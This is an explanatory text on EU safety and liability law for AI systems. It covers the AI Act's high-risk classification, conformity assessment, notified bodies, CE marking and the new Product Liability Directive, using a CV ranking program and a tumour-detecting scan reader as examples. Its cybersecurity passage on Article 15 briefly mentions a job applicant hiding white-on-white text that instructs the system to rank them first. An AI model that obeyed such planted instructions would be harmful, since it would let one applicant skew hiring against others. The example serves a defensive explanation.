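# Safety and certification requirements for AI systems: conformity assessment, human oversight and product liability

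## How the law deals with dangerous technology, before and after harm

Safety and liability law for AI systems determines whether a company may sell or use a system, who must watch it in operation, and who pays when it harms someone. The European Union adopted the AI Act, its general law on these systems, in 2024. *Article 3* of the Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Other jurisdictions rely more on court judgments, state laws or approval by a public authority. The EU and these other jurisdictions all use rules that apply before harm occurs and liability that applies afterwards, both of which are much older than AI.

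Some rules bind a company before anyone has been harmed, and lawyers often call these *ex ante* rules. They can ban a product, set requirements for its design and testing, require it to pass a check, or prohibit its sale without a permit. Because the dividing line is harm rather than sale, they also include a duty to collect data on a product already in use and an authority's power to order a recall. Liability, often called *ex post*, is a duty to pay compensation for harm that has already happened, and it normally requires a claimant, a court and proof.

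The European Commission called safety and liability "two sides of the same coin" in the explanatory memorandum to its proposed *AI Liability Directive* (2022), which it has since withdrawn. It reasoned that safety rules reduce risks without eliminating them, so liability rules must deal with the damage that still occurs. The prospect of paying compensation also gives companies an economic reason to obey the safety rules.

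Regulators can act on dangers that would never lead to a lawsuit, for example because victims cannot trace the harm to its source, and they can restrain companies that could not pay for the damage they might cause. But regulators seldom know how much risk each company creates. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, considered a regulator who must set one standard of care for all companies, which leads those with small risks to spend too much on precautions and those with large risks to spend too little. Under liability, companies choose their own precautions, and they usually know their own products best. Courts can also apply liability to dangers that no regulator foresaw. Shavell concluded that using both regulation and liability is generally better than using either alone. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs.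 Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, likewise found that rules set in advance can correct the weaknesses of negligence law under uncertainty.

Only liability law compensates victims. Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that amended the AI Act, fines from the AI Office (the Commission's enforcement unit for AI) go into the Union's general budget, not to victims. But compensation cannot help a patient who has died of a missed tumour, though it may help the family.

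Safety rules can also matter in a liability case. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the new Product Liability Directive, sets the rules for compensation for defective products. If a claimant shows that a product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to guard against the damage they suffered, the court must presume that the product is defective unless the defendant rebuts the presumption.

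### Fault and strict liability

Fault liability, also called negligence, is a duty to pay for harm caused by carelessness. A customer who slips on spilt milk in a supermarket has a good claim if the staff left the puddle there for an hour, but probably none if the bottle broke ten seconds earlier. Strict liability is a duty to pay without proof of carelessness. In many legal systems, if a firm blasting rock with explosives sends a stone through a neighbour's roof, it must pay for the damage however careful it was. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, describes negligence as the dominant rule, with strict liability applying mainly to especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives.

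In a negligence case, the judge must decide how much care was appropriate and how much the defendant took. Under strict liability, the judge considers only the harm and its cause. Assessing care can be slow and costly when the case involves AI. The European Commission warned in 2022 that because AI systems are complex, opaque and autonomous, victims may struggle to find out who is liable or may be unable to afford to prove their case.

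Product liability is strict only in that the claimant need not prove that the manufacturer was careless. The claimant must still prove the damage, the causal link and, unlike the neighbour with the broken roof, a defect. Under the new directive, software counts as a product, and a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. A careful developer can therefore owe compensation for a defective system, but a victim has no product liability claim if the system had no defect.

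The European Union has common rules for product liability but none for fault-based claims over AI. The Commission's 2022 proposal would have made such claims easier to prove by creating a rebuttable presumption of causality and letting courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission officially withdrew the proposal in October 2025, according to *AI liability directive*, a European Parliament page that tracks the file. Claims over carelessness with an AI system therefore still fall under the national laws of the 27 member states.

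### The parties

The AI Act uses "operator" for six kinds of company or person, and *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) maps these roles and how a company can move from one to another. The central role is the developer, which the Act calls the provider. This is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name or trademark. A company that orders a program from a contractor and sells it under its own brand is therefore legally the developer, even though it didn't build the program, and the same is true if it gives the program away. Product liability law uses the word "manufacturer" and defines it in much the same way.

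Many developers build their products around someone else's general-purpose model, which can perform a wide range of tasks and fit into many different systems. If the product is a high-risk system, meaning one that the European Union's AI Act subjects to its full safety requirements because of its use, the model's supplier and the developer will have to agree in writing on what information, technical access and other help the developer gets. The Act exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools and components from this duty, but the exemption does not cover general-purpose models.

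An importer is a person or company in the Union that places on the Union market a system bearing the name of a person or company outside it. If a defective product comes from outside the Union, the importer is liable alongside the manufacturer, so claimants who might otherwise have to pursue a manufacturer abroad can claim against the importer. The remaining operators are the distributor, who passes a system along the supply chain; the authorised representative, who acts in the Union on a foreign developer's written mandate; and the maker of a product that contains AI.

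The deployer is the organisation or professional that uses the system in its work. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe at home is not a deployer. A hospital that writes its own diagnostic program and puts it into service under its own name is both a developer and a deployer.

The deployer's organisation usually has an overseer, whose task is to monitor the system's output and, where necessary, question, override or stop it. The overseer is not an operator under the statute, and the organisation is legally responsible for putting suitable people in that role. The 2026 amendment softened the general duty to train staff in the use of AI, but the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) points out that deployers of high-risk systems still face more specific competence and training requirements.

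An affected person is someone the system's output is about or matters to. That person does not have to use the system or even know that it exists. Article 3 of the AI Act now contains about seventy definitions but does not define "affected person", although the phrase appears in the definition of AI literacy.

### Two examples

Suppose a small firm sells a program that ranks job applicants under its own name. The firm is the developer, and the much larger company whose general-purpose model it built on is the model supplier. An employer with several hundred applications for one post is the deployer, the recruiter who reads the ranked list is the overseer, and the applicants are the affected people. Suppose also that the program marks down anyone with a gap in their employment history, which pushes many parents down the list. An applicant in 140th place is rejected and cannot tell why. *AI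 Act*, the European Commission's public overview of the law, uses hiring as an example to explain that AI needs rules because it is often impossible to find out why a system reached a decision, which makes it hard to judge whether someone was unfairly disadvantaged. The overview lists CV-sorting software among the high-risk uses.

Liability offers this applicant little. The European Union's new directive covers death and personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data, with exceptions for property and data in professional use. It does not cover the loss of a job. IAPP (2022), an association of privacy professionals, reported that the Commission used the example of a wrongly rejected applicant in 2022 to show that such a person cannot claim under product liability and has to rely on national fault law, with its requirements of proof.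 If hundreds of applicants did sue and win, the small firm might not have the money to pay them.

The other example is a program that reads medical scans in a hospital. The developer is a medical software company, and if it is American there will usually also be an importer. The hospital is the deployer, the radiologist is the overseer and the patient is the affected person. Suppose the program fails to mark a small tumour on a chest scan, the radiologist misses it too, and the patient learns of the cancer a year later. The harm is bodily, so product liability can cover it if the program was defective. The patient may also have a fault claim against the hospital or the radiologist under national law. Either claim will be hard to prove, because the disease would have done some damage anyway and the patient has to show what the error added.

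The rules that apply before harm matter a great deal to the rejected applicant, because the harm is hard to notice and product liability does not cover most of it. The patient has a stronger claim to compensation afterwards. The scan reader is also subject to two sets of safety rules, because the EU already had a law on medical devices when it passed the AI Act.

### The European method and its timetable

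The AI Act adopts the method the EU has long used for products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. The Act states requirements in broad terms, for example that the data used to train a high-risk system must meet certain quality criteria, and standards bodies supply the technical detail. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard, written at the Commission's request, whose reference appears in the EU's Official Journal. A developer who follows one benefits from a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities treat the requirements the standard covers as met unless someone shows otherwise. Before the system goes on sale, it must pass through a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that it meets the requirements. For some products an independent organisation, called a notified body, takes part in the assessment, while for others the developer carries it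 out alone. The developer then declares compliance and affixes the CE marking. The Act defines this marking as the developer's indication that the system conforms, so it does not signify approval by a public authority.

This machinery is only partly in operation, because the Union postponed the high-risk rules in 2026, in part for want of finished standards.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, enters into force; its parts apply in stages |
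| 27 July 2026 | Its amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, enters into force |
| 9 December 2026 | The new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market from this day |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules apply to listed uses, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules apply to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The Council of the European Union's *Voting result* (2026) shows that the Council, where the member states' governments vote, gave the amendment its final approval on 29 June 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives 29 May as the date the legislators adopted it. The May date looks like an error, because the Official Journal dates the Parliament's own position to 16 June.

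The start date of the new liability rules has also caused confusion. As first printed, the directive covered products placed on the market "after 9 December 2026", while the old directive of 1985 still applied to products placed on the market before that date. Products placed on the market on 9 December would have fallen under neither. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed this gap by changing "9 December" to "8 December".

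As of 6 December 2026, neither the high-risk requirements nor the new liability rules apply yet, and older systems will stay outside them for some time. A scan reader that reached the market in 2025 remains under the 1985 directive. The AI Act's high-risk rules will cover a system already on the market when they start to apply only if its design later changes significantly. A ranking program that goes on sale in November 2027 and is not significantly redesigned can therefore stay in use without ever meeting them, unless it is intended for public authorities. In that case, its developer and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030.

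## Which AI systems are high-risk and what they must satisfy

The AI Act defines "high-risk" in Article 6. A system is high-risk if it belongs to certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or serves a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment. The Act also bans a few practices, including social scoring, and requires chatbot developers to make clear that people are talking to a machine. Most systems fall into none of these groups and have no specific safety duties.

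### Regulated products

An AI system is high-risk under Article 6(1) if it meets two conditions. It must be a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU laws in Annex I, which apply to toys, lifts, medical devices and many other products. Those laws must also require an outside body to assess the product before sale.

A safety component is a part whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. In a lift, software that keeps the doors from closing on a passenger is a safety component, but software that sends empty cabins to busy floors is not, provided its failure cannot hurt anyone.

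The original Act did not explain the term "safety function". An amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), ties it to the purpose that the developer gives the component. It also excludes systems that serve only convenience, efficiency, quality control or similar ends unrelated to safety. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the new test as narrower. The narrowing is limited, because a system still counts if its failure would endanger health and safety, whatever its developer built it for. The amendment also removes products from the high-risk category if they need outside assessment only for reasons such as radio interference.

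The Act's requirements do not apply directly to high-risk AI in aircraft, cars and, since the amendment, machinery. Lawmakers intend to write matching requirements into each sector's own rules, and the Commission must have those for machinery in place by 2 August 2028. Medical devices remain directly under the Act, but by 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where it will limit particular AI Act duties because product law already gives equal or better protection.

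### Listed uses and the exemption for minor tasks

Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. The annex lists specific uses within each area. Under essential services, for example, it includes credit scoring but not systems that detect financial fraud.

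The Commission can add uses to the list without new legislation only if they fall within these eight areas and pose at least as much risk as the uses already listed. It must weigh, among other things, whether people can opt out of the result, how much power the deployer has over them, and whether the harm can easily be reversed.

Some systems work in a listed area but do little there. Under Article 6(3), such a system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. The exemption is open to a system that does one of these things:

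- performs a narrow procedural task, such as spotting duplicate files;
- improves work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a report;
- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- prepares material for an assessment, for example by translating documents.

A system that profiles people can never use the exemption. The Act takes its definition of profiling from the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law: automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work, health or reliability. The exemption is meant for minor tasks that leave the judgement about a person to someone else. Profiling doesn't fit because a profile is already a judgement, and whoever decides next will start from it. A flat rule also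 means authorities don't have to show how much a score influenced a particular recruiter, which an outsider could hardly ever prove.

A developer who relies on the exemption must write down its reasoning before release, show it to the authorities on request and register the system in an EU database. According to the law firm Cooley, the Commission wanted to abolish the registration requirement, but Parliament and Council kept it in a simpler form. Without registration, authorities would have no list of the systems whose developers had claimed the exemption.

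The *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how the European Commission interprets these rules. The Commission published them on 19 May, more than three months after the legal deadline. They are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

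Under the draft guidelines, a developer cannot avoid the high-risk label simply by having a person approve the output. The law firm Hogan Lovells explains that this is because oversight does not change a system's purpose or the area in which it works. Human involvement matters only as evidence that one of the exemption's conditions applies. Angene (2026) concludes in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* that an employer's tool that materially influences hiring may be high-risk even if a human makes the final decision.

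### Four systems classified

The program that ranks job applicants is high-risk because Annex III lists systems that filter job applications and evaluate candidates. It remains high-risk even though the developer might argue that ranking only prepares the recruiter's decision, because evaluating each applicant from personal data is profiling. That argument is also factually weak, since a recruiter who reads only the top 30 files has in effect rejected the applicant in 140th place without opening their file.

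The scan reader is high-risk through the product route, not through Annex III, which does not mention medical diagnosis. EU medical device law treats diagnostic software as a device in its own right, and a program that informs decisions about cancer needs a notified body's assessment. The scan reader's developer cannot use the exemption for minor tasks, which applies only to Annex III. The hospital's appointment software, which is not a medical device, is not high-risk.

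A general chatbot is harder to classify. If a manager pastes forty CVs into one and asks for the best five, whether the chatbot is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which the Act defines by what the developer states in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. In the European Commission's reading, if these materials present the system as broadly applicable and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes those uses. The chatbot is then high-risk, and its developer must meet all the requirements for high-risk systems. Prohibiting use for hiring in the terms of service does not change this if the advertisements show the chatbot screening candidates. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) calls this in effect a presumption against broadly marketed systems and notes that many developers promote their products for recruitment.

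If the developer has excluded recruitment as a use, clearly and everywhere, the chatbot is not high-risk as sold. The manager's employer may then take on the developer's duties by giving the chatbot a new purpose. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on when that happens.

A court could reject the Commission's reading. The Act distinguishes a system's intended purpose from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which it defines as use outside that purpose. Yet the draft relies on what is feasible and foreseeable to decide the intended purpose of a broadly marketed system. A developer could object that not mentioning hiring doesn't show it intended the system for hiring. The Commission could answer that the developer promised help with any office task, which includes hiring.

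A tool that only puts CVs into a common layout is the easiest case for the exemption. If it copies text between fields by fixed rules, it may not be an AI system. If it uses AI, it performs a narrow procedural task. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory statements before its articles, gives turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of such a task. The developer must still document and register the tool. The position changes if the tool adds a line on each candidate's strengths or a score for "fit", because it then evaluates people.

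### What the developer must produce

Articles 9 to 15 contain the requirements for high-risk systems. These requirements protect health, safety and fundamental rights, including privacy and freedom from discrimination. They therefore cover the unfairly rejected job applicant, even though product liability does not cover a lost job. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that the amendment left most of this text unchanged.

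Article 9 requires a **risk management system**, a documented process that continues throughout the system's life. The developer identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of normal use, estimates the risks of both normal use and foreseeable misuse, and adds any risks it learns about after release. It must first reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then control those it cannot eliminate, and finally inform and, where appropriate, train deployers. It only has to address risks that design, development or adequate technical information can reasonably reduce. It must also consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups.

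The remaining risk must be acceptable both for each hazard and overall. The developer of the scan reader might decide before testing that the program must find 95 of every 100 tumours. A program that just meets this threshold misses 5. If radiologists miss 10 in 100 on their own, and if the program's misses and theirs were independent, both would miss 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005 of tumours, or one in 200. The actual figure would probably be higher, because a faint tumour is hard for both to detect. The developer must set its thresholds in advance, but the Act gives no number for an acceptable risk and no formula for weighing missed tumours against false alarms. It also does not specify who judges acceptability, so the developer is the first to judge it. Acceptability is even harder to judge for the ranking program, because there is no agreed unit for measuring discrimination.

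Under Article 10 the developer must show where its **data** came from, how it prepared them, what assumptions it made and which gaps it found. The data used to train and test the system must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also suit the place and setting of use, so scans from one hospital's machines may not be enough for a program sold across Europe. The developer must look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps against them. If the ranking program was trained on past hiring decisions in which recruiters passed over people with career gaps, it may have learned to do the same, which would put parents at a disadvantage. The check for bias should reveal this.

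Testing for bias sometimes requires sensitive information, such as applicants' ethnicity or health. The developer may use this information only where strictly necessary and where other data would be inadequate, and must delete it after correcting the bias. The amendment moved this permission into a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers and to other AI systems, without requiring those newly covered to look for bias.

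Article 11 requires the developer to prepare **technical documentation** before the system goes on sale, showing authorities how the system meets each requirement. The developer must keep it up to date and available for ten years after release. Smaller companies, such as the one that sells the ranking program, will be able to use a simplified form from the Commission, which notified bodies must accept.

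Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically. For the scan reader, useful **logs** would show which version of the program read a scan, when, and what it marked. Developers must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Logs kept for only six months would be gone by the time the patient learns of the missed tumour a year later, so a developer of cancer software would have trouble defending that period as suitable.

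Deployers receive **instructions for use** under Article 13. These state what the system is for, how accurate it was in testing, what may make it less accurate and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups. They also explain how to interpret the output and read the logs, and must describe the arrangements for human oversight under Article 14. A recruiter should learn from the instructions if the ranking is unreliable for applicants with career gaps, but Article 13 gives the applicants no right to see them.

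Article 15 requires an appropriate level of **accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity**, but again sets no numerical threshold. The developer must declare the system's accuracy and the metric used to measure it. Robustness means the system can handle errors and faults, for example through a backup. If the system keeps learning after release, the developer must also guard against feedback loops. A program that ranks applicants, for instance, would reinforce its own biases if it learned from its own shortlists. Cybersecurity includes protection against people who tamper with the training data or craft inputs to fool the model. For example, an applicant might use white text on a white page to hide an instruction to rank them first.

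### Environmental harm

Article 1 of the Act lists environmental protection among the fundamental rights the Act aims to protect, and according to a recital, it should be considered when judging how severe a harm is. A lawyer could argue from this that risk management must cover environmental damage. But no article sets a limit based on this aim, and Articles 9 to 15 do not cap a system's electricity use, water use or emissions.

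The definition of a serious incident covers the environment more explicitly, because it includes serious environmental harm. It covers a river poisoned by a faulty control program at a waterworks, but not a data centre's everyday electricity use, however large, because nothing has gone wrong with the system.

Developers of general-purpose models must state the model's energy consumption in their technical documentation. If they have not measured it, they may estimate it from the computing resources used. Developers who release models under free and open-source licences are exempt, except for the most capable models. The Act also requires the Commission to ask standards bodies for ways to reduce energy use. These provisions produce information and guidance, so a developer that reports very high consumption still complies.

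### Regulating by use or by capability

Most of these rules depend on what a system is for. The case for regulating in this way has four premises:

1. The harm that a system can do depends mainly on where its output goes. One model can write a birthday poem or rank job applicants.
2. Nobody can judge whether a system is safe enough without knowing its task, because the task determines which errors matter and how many are tolerable.
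3. Safety work costs money, so the law should require it only where the likely harm justifies the cost.
4. A developer's own statements show what a system is for well enough for authorities to enforce the rules.

The conclusion is that the law should attach safety duties only to a list of risky uses. The premises about harm and testing are convincing in the two examples. A crude scoring formula can shut parents out of a job as effectively as an advanced model, and an error rate that is fine for suggesting films would be intolerable for finding tumours. The premise about cost is sound in principle, but a list applies it imprecisely, since two programs for the same use can carry very different risks. Reliance on the developer's statements is the weakest part of the argument, as the chatbot example shows.

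Critics can also argue that a highly capable general-purpose model might help someone attack a power grid or make a weapon, although no developer sells it for that purpose. The danger comes from the model's capabilities and carries over to every product built on it. A law based only on listed uses, such as those in Annex III, would impose no safety duties on the model until someone put it to one of those uses.

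According to the European Parliament's research service, the Act regulates AI systems by risk and general-purpose models by capability, so it does not look only at use. A model has "high-impact capabilities" if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Act as adopted in 2024 presumes this when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. Developers of such models must manage systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm that stems from these capabilities and can spread through the products that rely on them. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses one commitment in the code of practice for these developers, which is to assign named responsibilities for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking that risk.

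This answers the critics only in part. The definition compares a model with the current leading models, so as they improve, an older model could fall out of the class while remaining just as useful to an attacker. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so it mostly does not cover a dangerous model that its developer never releases. These gaps are reasons to strengthen the rules on capability, but they do not weaken the case for rules on use, because a law based on capability alone would miss the ranking program if it ran on a small, simple model.

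Lawmakers have already begun to mix the two approaches. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned the sale of systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for that purpose and any system whose capabilities make such images a foreseeable and reproducible result, unless the developer has taken reasonable and adequate precautions. The European Commission's draft interpretation of the chatbot case is similar, because a system's capabilities help determine its intended purpose in law when it has no clear stated limits.

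## Conformity assessment: how a system is cleared for the European market

The conformity assessment of a high-risk system covers the requirements of Articles 9 to 15. For most of the uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment, the developer carries out the assessment itself, and no outside review is required before the system goes on sale.

Conformity assessment means demonstrating whether a product, process or organisation fulfils specified requirements, a definition that *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) takes from general EU product law. Certification is narrower, because it requires an outside body to attest the result in writing. A licence is permission from a public authority, which the AI Act does not require. An audit examines how an organisation works and need not decide whether it may sell a particular product, although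 some conformity assessments include audits.

Article 43 assigns the procedure mainly according to why a system is high-risk.

| System | Who checks it before sale | Longest certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses other than biometrics, such as recruitment | The developer | None |
| Listed biometric systems, standards applied in full | The developer or a notified body, as the developer chooses | Four years, if a notified body is used |
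| Listed biometric systems, standards missing or applied in part | A notified body | Four years |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own law requires, usually a notified body | Five years |

### Internal control

The developer's own check is called internal control, and Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the legal text. The developer first verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. This system is the company's written policies and procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products and for assigning responsibility. EN 18286 is the European standard for it. The developer then examines the technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements. Finally, the developer verifies that the design process and the plans for monitoring after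 release match the documentation.

Annex VI does not require the reviewer to be independent of the design team. In the small firm that sells the ranking program, the engineer who chose the training data may also decide whether the data were good enough. The firm may also be able to use a simplified quality management system. The 2026 amendment extended this option from the very smallest companies to all small and medium-sized ones without partner or linked companies.

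### Assessment by a notified body

Under Annex VII, the developer applies to a notified body of its choice and must declare that it has not submitted the same application to another. The developer therefore cannot run several assessments at once and keep the most favourable.

The notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation. According to the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the body gets full access to the training and test data where it needs them. It can demand further evidence or tests, and if it is not satisfied with the developer's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself. It can inspect the trained model and its parameters only after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient.

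If the system meets the requirements, the notified body issues a certificate. Otherwise it must refuse and give detailed reasons. If the training data is at fault, the developer must retrain the system before applying again. After certification, the notified body audits the developer periodically and may retest the system, neither of which happens under internal control.

Among the listed uses, only biometric systems can fall under this procedure. These systems identify people at a distance, sort them by sensitive characteristics or infer their emotions. The European Commission's *Article 43* allows their developers to choose internal control only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications, which are technical rules the Commission itself adopts. A developer of face recognition software therefore needs a notified body if neither exists or if it has followed only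 part of the standard. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the software, a public supervisory authority takes the notified body's place.

The 2026 amendment also made the AI Office responsible for some of the outside assessments required before sale. These cover biometric systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company, and systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. The Commission passes the work to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf, but the developer still pays.

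### AI in regulated products

For AI in products listed in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices, lifts and toys, the developer follows the procedure in the law covering that type of product. The assessor must also check the AI Act's requirements as part of that procedure.

Some product laws provide for an examination of the product but not of the manufacturer's quality management system, and the Act, as adopted in 2024, did not fill this gap. Jacobs and colleagues argue that a single inspection is inconclusive for a system that keeps learning or whose workings are opaque, because much depends on how the company deals with unexpected behaviour. They also found that the Commission's proposed amendment would have allowed some manufacturers to have their organisation assessed without anyone testing the AI system. The final text requires both checks, as well as later surveillance of the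 quality management system.

Product laws sometimes let a manufacturer avoid outside assessment by following harmonised standards. The amended Article 43 keeps this option, but only for manufacturers who also apply harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. A toy maker could then assess its own AI toy. Having this option does not change a product's classification, so the toy would still be high-risk.

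Another gap remains for custom-made medical devices, which manufacturers produce for one patient on prescription. EU law exempts most of them from outside assessment, even when they are risky. An AI system in an exempt device is therefore not high-risk through the product route, and none of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply. Jacobs and colleagues call this a failure of legislative design that needs urgent correction.

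These procedures no longer apply to machinery, because the European Union's amendment moved it to Section B of Annex I of the AI Act, alongside cars and aircraft. A manufacturer of an AI-controlled press will follow the Machinery Regulation instead. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act.

The European Parliament wanted to move all the product laws to Section B, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The final amendment moved only machinery, so medical devices stay in Section A and their developers must meet both the AI Act and medical device law in one assessment. Experts at a November 2026 conference were still asking for simpler rules for AI in healthcare products, according to RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy*.

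### Declaration, marking and registration

Once the assessment is complete, the developer signs an EU declaration of conformity under Article 47, taking responsibility for the system's compliance. The declaration identifies the system, states that it complies with the Act and names any standards and notified body involved. The developer must keep the declaration for ten years. If several EU laws apply to the product, one declaration covers them all.

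The developer then affixes the CE marking under Article 48. For software delivered online, a digital marking is enough if users can easily find it in the interface. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number follows the marking, so a buyer who knows this can tell whether the assessment was purely internal.

Article 49 requires developers to register most systems for listed uses in an EU database before sale. Public authorities that use such systems must register too. Entries on policing, migration and border control go into a section closed to the public, and systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers. The public entries include the system's purpose, a short account of how it works, the declaration and the instructions for use. If the rejected job applicant knows which ranking program the employer used, they could therefore read its instructions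 in the database, even though Article 13 gives them no right to demand them.

Article 44 limits how long a certificate lasts, but a notified body can renew it after a new assessment. If the system stops meeting the requirements, the body must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate unless the developer corrects the problem by the body's deadline. The developer must be able to appeal. A system that passed internal control has no certificate, so its clearance does not expire, but authorities can still order the developer to correct the system or take it off the market.

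### The two examples

Suppose the firm with the ranking program first releases it in January 2028, after the rules for listed uses have started to apply. The firm checks its quality management system, reviews its own documentation and confirms that both match its practice. It signs the declaration, adds a digital CE marking, registers the program and starts selling. If the firm never tested how the program treats career gaps, nobody else is required to catch the omission before the first employer uses it.

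If the developer of the scan reader releases it after 2 August 2028, it first applies to a notified body for medical devices. The assessors examine the company's procedures and the program's documentation under both laws. They may ask how well the program finds faint tumours on scans from older machines, and can demand a new test if the developer's answer is weak. The developer can sign its declaration and affix the marking only after certification. It does not register the program in the AI Act's database, because the program is high-risk through the product route, but device law has its own database.

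### Changes after the assessment

Under Article 43(4), a system needs a new conformity assessment after a **substantial modification**. This is a change after release that the developer did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose. The rule applies even if the system stays with the same user and is not resold.

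Changes that the developer planned and documented from the start do not require a new conformity assessment. For a system that keeps learning in use, the documentation must describe the planned changes to the system and its performance, and how the developer will keep the system compliant. The US Food and Drug Administration approves comparable plans for medical software.

The line is difficult to draw for a retrained model, because retraining can alter millions of internal values without changing the program's purpose or anything users see. For example, the developer of the scan reader might write in the original documentation that it will retrain the program every six months on scans from the same types of machine, and release a new version only if that version still finds at least 95 of every 100 tumours in a fixed test. A new version that passes is then a planned change. If the developer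 adds children's scans and starts to market the program for children, the intended purpose has changed and the program needs a new assessment.

Most cases fall between these. Suppose the firm with the ranking program retrains it, without having planned to, on two more years of hiring decisions. Overall accuracy rises slightly, but applicants with career gaps drop further down the list. The change affects compliance because it worsens a bias that the developer had a duty to look for. But the firm must repeat its bias tests to discover this and to know whether it must do a new assessment. A cautious developer would therefore have to repeat much of the assessment after every unplanned retraining.

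The same problem can arise without any action by the firm. If the supplier of the general-purpose model replaces it with a newer version, the ranking may change suddenly. The firm's written agreement with the supplier can require advance notice, which would at least give the firm time to test the new version.

Under internal control, the developer decides whether a change is substantial. Under Annex VII, the developer must tell the notified body about any change that could affect compliance, and the notified body decides whether the change needs a new assessment or a supplement to the existing certificate. Medical device law has its own procedure for reporting changes to the notified body.

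### Systems already on the market

Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules take effect are exempt until their design changes significantly. Under the amendment, a developer that lawfully released at least one unit of a type and model before the deadline can keep selling that type and model afterwards without certification.

This works well for lifts, where each unit is a physical object. Software has no obvious units, and a developer could argue that supplying a ranking program to one customer in November 2027 allows it to sell the same program to hundreds of employers in later years. The wording supports that argument as long as the design stays the same. The rule therefore gives developers a reason to release a system early and avoid redesigning it afterwards, even when changes would make it safer.

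The Act is less clear about how much an older system can change and still be exempt. The article refers to "significant changes", while the amendment's recital first says that the exemption lasts as long as the design "remains unchanged" and then repeats the article's test. A recital of the original Act treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. On that reading, correcting a spelling mistake in the menu would not affect the exemption, but retraining that affects accuracy or bias may end it. The developer also cannot easily rely on changes planned in an initial assessment, because an older system never had one under the Act.

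### Notified bodies and their capacity

To become a notified body, a testing organisation usually first obtains accreditation, in which a national accreditation body confirms its technical competence. It then applies to the notifying authority, the public body that each member state appoints for this purpose. The authority checks the organisation's competence and independence and designates it. *Notification*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes notification as the official message to the Commission and the other member states. The organisation can begin work if none of them objects within the set period.

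Each designation covers only certain kinds of system. The amendment introduced a list of codes that cover both the field of use and the technology. A body that assesses the scan reader would need the codes for medical devices and for AI that processes images and video. The list also has a code for emerging technologies, including AI agents.

The testing company DEKRA recently announced that the Dutch Accreditation Council had made it the first laboratory accredited under the Act, for biometric systems. Biometric Update's *Dekra to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems* also reported the accreditation. A state must still designate DEKRA before it becomes a notified body, and many states were not ready to designate anyone. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that tracks the Act, by 17 June 2026 it was clear which national authorities were responsible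 in 9 of the 27 member states, partly clear in 12 and unclear in 6. The legislators cited delays in national assessment arrangements as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

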